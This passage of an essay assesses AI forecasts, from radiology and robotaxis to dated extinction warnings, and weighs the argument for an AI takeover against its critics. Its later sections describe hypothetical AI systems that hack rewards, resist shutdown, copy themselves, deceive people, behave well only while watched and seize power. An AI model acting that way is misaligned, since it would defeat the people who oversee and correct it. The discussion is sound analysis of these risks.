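The economist Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates two claims in Hinton's remark. The first, that AI would take over reading images, was within Hinton's expertise. The second, that people should therefore stop training radiologists, depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators work.

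Hinton's first claim was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But in 2025 most such models could still detect only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. Hinton said that year that he had been talking only about image analysis, but even there he expected too much too soon.

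The second claim was wrong. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes on supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all of the diagnosis, each radiologist could have handled 50 per cent more patients, and with the same demand a third of the jobs would have been unnecessary. Demand did grow, but by much less than that 50 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Since the number of radiologists still went up, AI can't have taken over most of the diagnosis.

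One reason is that America's public health insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Private insurers are wary too, because one faulty program could harm far more patients than one careless doctor.

Hinton's error may have steered some people away from radiology. The doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. But critics sometimes apply the example too broadly. In its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts his remark with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists around San Francisco. Hinton had made no forecast about technologists, who operate the scanners.

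### Driverless cars

Brooks's review of car companies' forecasts found that they made more promises than Hinton did and missed them more often. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, wrongly predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said, also wrongly, that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

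Driverless taxis now operate on a large scale. Waymo runs them in 13 areas of the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, a record for the state. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes them an expensive replacement for human drivers.

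Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). They still make mistakes that few human drivers would. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the construction zones.

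The companies were right that cars could learn to drive themselves, but wrong by years about when. They also underestimated how long it takes to turn a car that can handle most roads into a service that works nearly everywhere. A developer can make a language model available worldwide on the day of its release, but a taxi company needs vehicles, depots and permits in each new city.

### Ninety per cent of code

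In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By September 2025, the end of that period, AI was writing far less than 90 per cent of the world's code.

Amodei maintained that October that it was already true at Anthropic and some of its customers. The first solid figure for the company came a year later, in a securities filing. Infobae (October 2026) reported in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

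Even if Anthropic reached 90 per cent only in September 2026, Amodei was off by a year about his own company, a small error compared with Simon's, which ran to decades. But Anthropic makes the model and has strong reasons to use it, so its figure is weak evidence about code in general, which the forecast seemed to cover. Anthropic's engineers also still have jobs, though they increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line.

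Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. The deadline is 2030, so nobody can score the warning yet. More recently, he has argued that AI may also change and expand some kinds of work.

### Ability, use and replacement

Sarma and colleagues distinguish forecasts of what AI can do, how widely people deploy it, and how much it changes society. Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more often than they have overestimated them. They underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, and Cotra underestimated progress in mathematics again in 2026. The forecasts for 2025 are the main exception, since they were about right overall and Cotra's own were too high.

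Forecasts of deployment have erred in both directions. Driverless cars arrived later than forecast, but AI revenue in 2025 was almost double the median forecast. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes another forecast that was too low. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Many people thought that figure extravagant, but companies were on track to invest between $650 billion and $700 billion.

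The forecasts that were clearly too fast were that AI would soon replace people. A company can pay for AI that helps its radiologists or programmers long before it can do without them. Replacing them requires AI to do every part of the job that matters, and somebody to accept responsibility when it fails. Benchmarks test only the parts whose answers are easy to check, and developers can train models on similar problems.

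The evidence is better for the errors in the benchmark forecasts than for the errors in the other direction. Hundreds of people made the benchmark forecasts under fixed rules, and the organisers published the results whichever way they turned out. Hinton's remark and the car companies' promises became famous because they failed. A systematic collection of job-loss forecasts might show that most were less extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament includes a question on how many people will be working or looking for work, but its answer is not due until 2030.

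Scored forecasts since 2021 have mostly underestimated AI's measured abilities. This weakens an objection critics often make to warnings about AI, that forecasters always expect too much and so the danger must be further away than people say. The failed predictions about radiologists and taxis support the narrower objection that a machine may do very well on tests and still take years to gain a large role in the world.

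A good forecasting record is also little help in deciding whose view of the danger to trust. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the risk they saw of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

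## Dated warnings of AI catastrophe

Most failed predictions about AI concerned what machines would be able to do, although critics often complain that people keep predicting an AI catastrophe that never comes. Very few credible warnings have named a date for a disaster, and the clearest failure is a guess Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1999 about a different technology. The best-known recent warnings either cover a period ending in 2030 or later or give no exact date.

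### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky began offering dates as a teenager. In October 1997, someone on a mailing list remarked that people like to place technological wonders safely 20 or 30 years away. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, "2008? How safe is that?" He was joking about how soon the wonders would come, not giving a warning.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that somebody would almost certainly misuse it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts this as a failed prediction of near-term extinction. Nobody had built such machines by 2010, so the date was wrong. His claim about what would happen if they were built remains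 untested.

In 1999 Yudkowsky saw AI as a rescue from nanotechnology and wanted superintelligence to arrive first. According to Garfinkel, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and it at first tried to build AGI itself. In 2001, still hopeful, Yudkowsky forecast that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, and he expected his own small team to build it. The forecast was badly wrong, but it was not a warning. Critics who claim he once said AI would kill everyone by 2010 have merged two predictions into one that he did not make.

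Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, treats the two separately but argues that both fit a pattern in which Yudkowsky becomes very confident of something dramatic about a new technology. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. When pressed on how big the jump would be, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion billion) in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and AI has since needed enormous amounts of both. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as if extinction were virtually certain. Garfinkel thinks the danger deserves extremely serious attention, but he also thinks people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than those of other intelligent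 people who have studied the question for a long time.

Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, so they cannot show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to this method in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people who break new ground will always have some bad misses, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, but he stood by the nanotechnology example. Some commenters had compared it to a silly school essay, and he answered that very few people of that age start an organisation to stop a disaster they expect within a decade.

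The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests, because Ngo also thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky is overconfident. Overconfidence would be a reason to lower Yudkowsky's probabilities but not to ignore his arguments, and it would have no bearing on the many other experts who are worried about AI.

### What OpenAI warned of in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. News outlets reported that the company considered the full model too dangerous to release, and people still cite the episode as a false alarm about AI.

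OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It did not warn that the model might escape or kill anyone. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

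OpenAI was probably too cautious about GPT-2, although the nine months when most people had only the weaker versions did little to test whether its caution was justified. It was right about the type of harm, since fraud is now one of the present-day problems that Ball says talk of extinction hides. The episode is fair evidence that a developer can overestimate how much damage people will do with a particular model, but it is irrelevant to whether a far more capable system could take over.

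### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed dated account of an AI catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems take over its programming and then its research, and finally become superintelligent. Late that year the company sees signs that its latest system is misaligned and has to decide whether to slow down.

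AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the fictional company OpenBrain slows down and people manage the transition carefully. In the other, OpenBrain keeps racing, and a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2030. The year in the title is when superintelligence arrives, and the date of the fatal ending has not yet passed.

Several newspapers and magazines have treated AI 2027 as a failed prediction. In January 2026, the business magazine Inc. ran a headline saying that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists this among a number of errors. The scenario's authors had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, which is compatible with thinking that AGI would probably arrive later. In AXRP's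 *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

The correction is accurate, but the authors share the blame for the confusion. They put 2027 in the title and called predictive accuracy their goal. They admit they did not report their medians very prominently, and they added a note about this to the top of the scenario only in November 2025.

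### How the scenario has scored

The story *AI 2027* includes many near-term predictions so that people can check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the numerical ones had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, something predicted to take 13 months takes 20. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

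In July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. It had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so faster progress may not explain the whole rise.

The story was less accurate about politics and society. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of either. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI. OpenBrain also protects itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees in the story, a standard the AI Futures Project doubts Anthropic and OpenAI have reached.

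Outsiders got similar results to the forecasters, who may be lenient in grading their own work. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that the magazine found the scenario largely right about AI companies' revenue, data centre spending and electricity use, and about AI's skill at coding and hacking. The magazine was more critical of the predictions about society. Its review also cited the consultant Johannes Haus, who split the scenario into 66 testable claims and until recently put real progress at about 70 per cent of the predicted pace. In the same review, Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". It is fiction, but unlike most warnings it contains claims that anyone can check.

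So far these grades cover only what AI can do and how people have responded to it. They do not test the predicted fatal ending, which depends on what a superintelligence would try to do and whether anyone could stop it. Even if every prediction about data centres built by 2027 proves correct, the prediction for 2030 could still be wrong.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published its authors' past estimates of when AGI would arrive. The table gives the year by which each man thought there was a 50 per cent chance of its arrival. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the early figures are their own rough reconstructions.

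| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Over the whole period, both men's dates moved much closer. Lifland cut ten years from his in 2022, partly because he, like most forecasters, had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. A reader who looked only at the last three rows would conclude that the date keeps moving later as it approaches, which is roughly how the newspapers reported it.

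The dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Their estimates of the chance that AGI will arrive before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent.

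METR's finding also exposed a weakness in the forecasters' methods. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4 per cent. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but dates that move by years within a few months are not a firm basis for planning.

Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. That assumption is useful for deciding whether to slow AI down. But if a government or the companies did slow it down and AGI did not arrive, nobody could tell whether the forecasts had been wrong.

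### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

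In that last sentence, Coxon reported what other people think is possible. He attached no probability to it, so it would not become false if everyone were still alive in 2031. He told CNN that he was afraid of AI making itself more intelligent, not of what current models can do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. On the chance that AI kills all humans, he wrote: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. His ten-year period ends in September 2036, at least five years after Coxon's date. "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. This is consistent with his estimate, which covers systems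 that companies may build over the next ten years.

Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He was describing a takeover, which people might survive, and he gave neither a percentage nor a year.

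All three warnings are unresolved, so they count as neither failures nor successes. They also do not show how common such fears are inside the companies, because Zeteo picked Coxon and eight others for having sounded the alarm. Several of the nine had worked at the same few companies, so their views are not independent. Their opinions still differed, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction.

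The warnings also gave outsiders little to check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had offered no proof and had not named a project that somebody could shut down, proposed a law or released an email showing a manager ignoring a danger. Such evidence would have helped show whether the companies were being reckless, but not whether superintelligence would kill people.

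### Crying wolf

In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people who warn about AI had a crying-wolf problem. He said companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending, and people were starting to discount the predictions.

Defenders of the warnings replied in 2025 that hardly any credible person had predicted a catastrophe by a date that had already passed. The famous appeals of 2023 contained no such dates. They included an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and an article by Yudkowsky in Time. Hinton said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong until 2043. When one defender asked on Twitter for failed predictions of an AI catastrophe, nobody offered a specific one.

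The reply is mostly right, but that search was weak evidence for it, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared its author's views. Undated warnings also should not get credit for never having missed a date.

Some campaigners have set the threshold for dangerous AI too low. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, because it thought they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models above the lower limit, and no catastrophe followed. The proposal was a precaution, not a forecast, but people who hear that a model might threaten humanity and then use it to write emails may understandably miss the difference. At least one defender of such warnings concedes that criticism of them will be fair if no AI capable of taking over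 has appeared by about 2035.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who announced the imminent arrival of AGI have already done damage. They meant to slow AI down, but they gave the AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and persuaded governments that the technology was indispensable. Marcus suspects this is part of the reason Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, pressed Anthropic so hard to allow military uses of its AI that Amodei had refused. He fears that nobody will listen to warnings when real AGI arrives, and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare for it.

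MIRI's early history partly supports Marcus's argument, since its founders responded to one feared technology by trying to build another as fast as possible. But Marcus does not show how much of the companies' wealth came from the warnings. Their revenue comes from customers, who presumably pay because the products are useful.

His claim that the warnings oversold AI has also held up poorly. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that AI was outcompeting human scientists only at menial work, such as autocomplete for programmers. Since then AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which experts had failed to resolve for more than twenty years. Those who said that AI would soon become very capable were closer to the truth than he was, regardless of whether their warnings helped the companies.

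### Whether to put a number on it

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) raises a different objection to Hubinger's figure. He points out that nobody has ever observed AI causing an extinction, and that no field has a record of predicting one. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but there is no such data behind the 10 per cent. Gold accepts that private estimates can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he argues that when the public hears a percentage from an "alignment science lead", it assumes the figure rests on a measurement. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

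He is right that the figure is not a frequency. Hubinger did write "I personally think", which is more of a caveat than most such figures get, but readers can easily miss it beside his job title.

The best defence of giving numerical probabilities is that people have to make decisions before the data exist, and words can hide large disagreements. Two people can agree that there is a "meaningful risk" when one means 2 per cent and the other means 60. In his exchange with Ngo, Garfinkel argued that it matters whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5 per cent or 99 per cent. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a charity that funds work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity. That work matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, but in nine out of ten if the chance is 10 per cent. A donor who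 hears only that AI is "very dangerous" cannot know which of these cases is meant.

Ngo replied that such decisions rarely depend on a factor of two, because everything else about them is so uncertain. This suggests that the difference between personal probabilities of 10 and 20 per cent probably means little, while the difference between 10 and 0.01 per cent could change what a government does. Hubinger's ">10%" is not very precise, since it sets a minimum and no maximum, but it does rule out the view that the danger is negligible, so critics have a definite claim to dispute.

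## The present argument for an AI takeover and its critics

Wiener and Vinge warned that people might lose control of machines cleverer than themselves, but neither explained why a machine would try to take control. Proponents now argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek it. Critics reply that even if power would be useful to a machine, that does not show the machine would conquer humanity, and they dispute the argument's other steps too.

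### The five premises

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a computer can fill a warehouse.
2. These systems will pursue goals. Someone who asks an AI to arrange a trip to New York wants it to compare flights, book one, and try another airline if the booking fails.
3. Training will not reliably give them the goals their makers intended. Developers once rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the race.
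4. Survival, resources and freedom from interference help with most goals. A robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way.
5. People would be unable to stop them. If a system has copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world, nobody can simply pull the plug.

The comparison with the brain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy that sets out the argument in unusual detail. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes the boat race. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes the coffee example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

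None of the premises requires an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. The fourth premise separates a takeover from an ordinary accident. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop people from cleaning it up.

### How far machines will surpass people

AI can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but no system outperforms people at everything. In the most dramatic versions of the argument, AI reaches that point through Good's intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that they will then improve themselves until they exceed people by as much as people exceed mice.

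Thorstad's main objection is to the speed of growth this requires. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad notes that in 1960 researchers fitted the same kind of curve to world population, which implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but population growth slowed.

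He also expects research to get harder once the easiest discoveries have been made. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (after inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more money and people into the work. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen.

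The chip example also suggests a reply. Chips kept improving because research effort grew as fast as the difficulty, and if AI does the research, each improvement adds to that effort. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes three times as much research as the last. If a doubling also makes the AI four times as productive at research, the next doubling takes three quarters as long, but if it makes the AI only twice as productive, the next takes 50 percent longer. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth.

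According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, infinite growth is possible only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero, although growth could be faster than exponential without that. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI enough to matter for safety. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic supports this moderate view, but doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

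Thorstad therefore has a good case against the most explosive forecasts, but the takeover argument does not depend on them. Carlsmith puts little weight on rapid self-improvement, and his argument requires only machines that outperform the best people in fields that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. If machines reach that level slowly, people will have more time to notice problems and fix them.

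### Whether machines will have the wrong goals

A common objection to the second premise is that AI is only a tool and does nothing until somebody gives it a task. Brookings accepts this but points out that a very capable tool can still do great damage if people describe the task badly. Developers are also building tools that act with less and less supervision. Tarsney explains that a language model on its own is not much of an agent, but developers can connect it to software that turns its plans into actions and reports the results back to it. They have good commercial reasons to do so, because a system that can carry out a long plan can replace paid work.

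The third premise is more controversial. Training can produce the wrong goal in two ways. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives examples of both but argues that they prove less than people think.

In the first case, developers reward the wrong thing. One simulated agent had to water tomatoes, and its reward depended on how few dry ones it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines the same mistake on a larger scale. Somebody asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to everyone alive because that is the fastest way to test millions of drugs.

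In the second case, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that only resembles the intended one. Developers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The problem wasn't visible in training because collecting keys there was a good way to get chests open.

Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best models, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours. It refused, explaining that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering.

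This is a good answer to Russell's story and to older fears of machines that carry out wishes literally. But a system could understand what people want and still act against it, as a swindler does. The premise is about what guides a system's actions, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of that. Thorstad acknowledges that a system aiming to disempower people would have no reason to say so.

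His stronger point is that the argument requires severe misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't endanger anyone. Defenders of the argument need to show that training would produce a system willing to sacrifice humanity for its goals. Evidence that training often produces slightly wrong goals, such as the examples with tomatoes and keys, doesn't show that.

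### Why a machine would seek power

The researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things. Bostrom developed this idea, which became known as instrumental convergence, in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, include staying switched on and gaining money, information, computing power and greater intelligence.

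Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without a survival instinct or ambition, it would resist being switched off or having its goal changed, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Since people might try either, it would have a motive to make sure they couldn't.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

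- power would help agents with many different goals;
- many intelligent agents will therefore seek power;
- they will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

The first claim is hard to deny, but the takeover argument depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks most would find it rather unappealing.

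Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either let people shut it down or go on to any one of nine other situations. If its goals rank all ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first only one time in ten, and otherwise the agent does better by staying on. More generally, for most possible goals, it is better to keep more options open.

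Thorstad objects that real agents don't get their goals at random. He himself, for example, could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but that doesn't make him 75 per cent likely to commit one, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous. Training shapes an AI's values, much as his upbringing shaped his.

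He also shows that the theorem can produce a silly result. He replaces the off switch with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways and can never leave. This "Dreamland" offers more options than the outside world, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. If that worked, engineers could easily make AI safe. If it wouldn't work, because a sensible agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents do.

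Tarsney defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. He proves that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses, but also that these senses don't always determine which of two options gives an agent more power. An agent that would be happy with almost any outcome mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody can predict which kind of power it will choose.

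The argument is strongest where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Nearly any goal then gives the agent a reason to take the chance, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the attempt has serious enough downsides. The theory predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much control, and trying for it is risky and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

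More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for another. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are each so polite that they would accept anything the others suggested, so every one of them has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and refuse to give way.

The fourth premise depends heavily on the third. Thorstad has other values that outweigh the money he could get by robbing banks, so he doesn't rob them. An AI with similar values might also find power useful and still leave people in charge, but one without them would have much less reason to hold back. Which kind developers will produce depends on how well training works and can't be settled by counting possible goals.

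### Whether people could stop it

Carlsmith lists ways an AI might gain power. It could break into computers, steal or earn money, run extra copies of itself, pay or deceive people into working for it, influence politics, or develop weapons. It might also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things people want.

He also describes obstacles to a takeover. Computer security will improve as AI does. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and many experiments need laboratories and workers that are hard to hide. A machine that outperforms any individual may still lose to a large organisation with AI systems of its own. He expects smaller failures to come first, such as an AI stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and thinks people may well contain these and tighten the rules. Such restraint has precedents, since nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors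 and most scientists have avoided human cloning.

Learning from accidents could still fail if AI improves too quickly, or if safe systems cost more than dangerous ones and careless companies gain an advantage. A system might also behave well for years and stop once good behavior no longer served its goals.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident about human control in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on the accounts, machines and permissions people give it. People can limit and audit these, as they do with other risky technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the paperclip story because a machine that interpreted instructions so foolishly would fail at small jobs, so nobody would put it in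 charge of large ones.

That is a strong reply to the fear of a clumsy machine, and the slow spread of driverless cars supports their view of adoption. The argument is weaker against a machine that does small jobs properly because it detects that people are watching. Their view also depends on companies carefully limiting what AI systems are permitted to do, even when a rival might gain customers by being less careful.

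Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic about a superintelligence built with methods like today's. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they stress that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so don't know what the systems will want. They mainly compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but whose descendants invented sweeteners with no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want similarly strange things, few of which would require living people.

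Proponents of the takeover argument can't say exactly how an AI would win, but they don't think they need to. They compare this to an amateur playing a top chess program, who can predict that the program will win without knowing what moves it will make.

Marcus considers the book the best attempt to supply the missing account of how AI would kill everyone, but he still finds this part unconvincing. He thinks the pessimists underestimate people and know very little about how wars work.

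The chess comparison only partly answers Marcus's objection. Chess programs have beaten people in countless games with fixed rules and no hidden information, but there is no record of wars against superintelligent machines. In a war, the machine would also need factories, energy and time, which intelligence can't always replace. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect people to lose, but much less reason to expect that nobody would survive. This makes Marcus's objection strong against the claim in the book's title, but weaker against the claim that people could permanently lose control.

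### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith's version of the argument has six steps, and he estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps hold, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six hold.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans, understands how to gain power, and beats the best people at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
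| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
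| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He doubted the third and fifth steps most. On the third, he thought that training might remove much of the tendency to seek power, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before a system was in wide use. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world. But he wasn't confident that people would recover if they had already let things get that bad.

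By May 2022, a year after he made the report public, he had raised his total to over 10 per cent. He had never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

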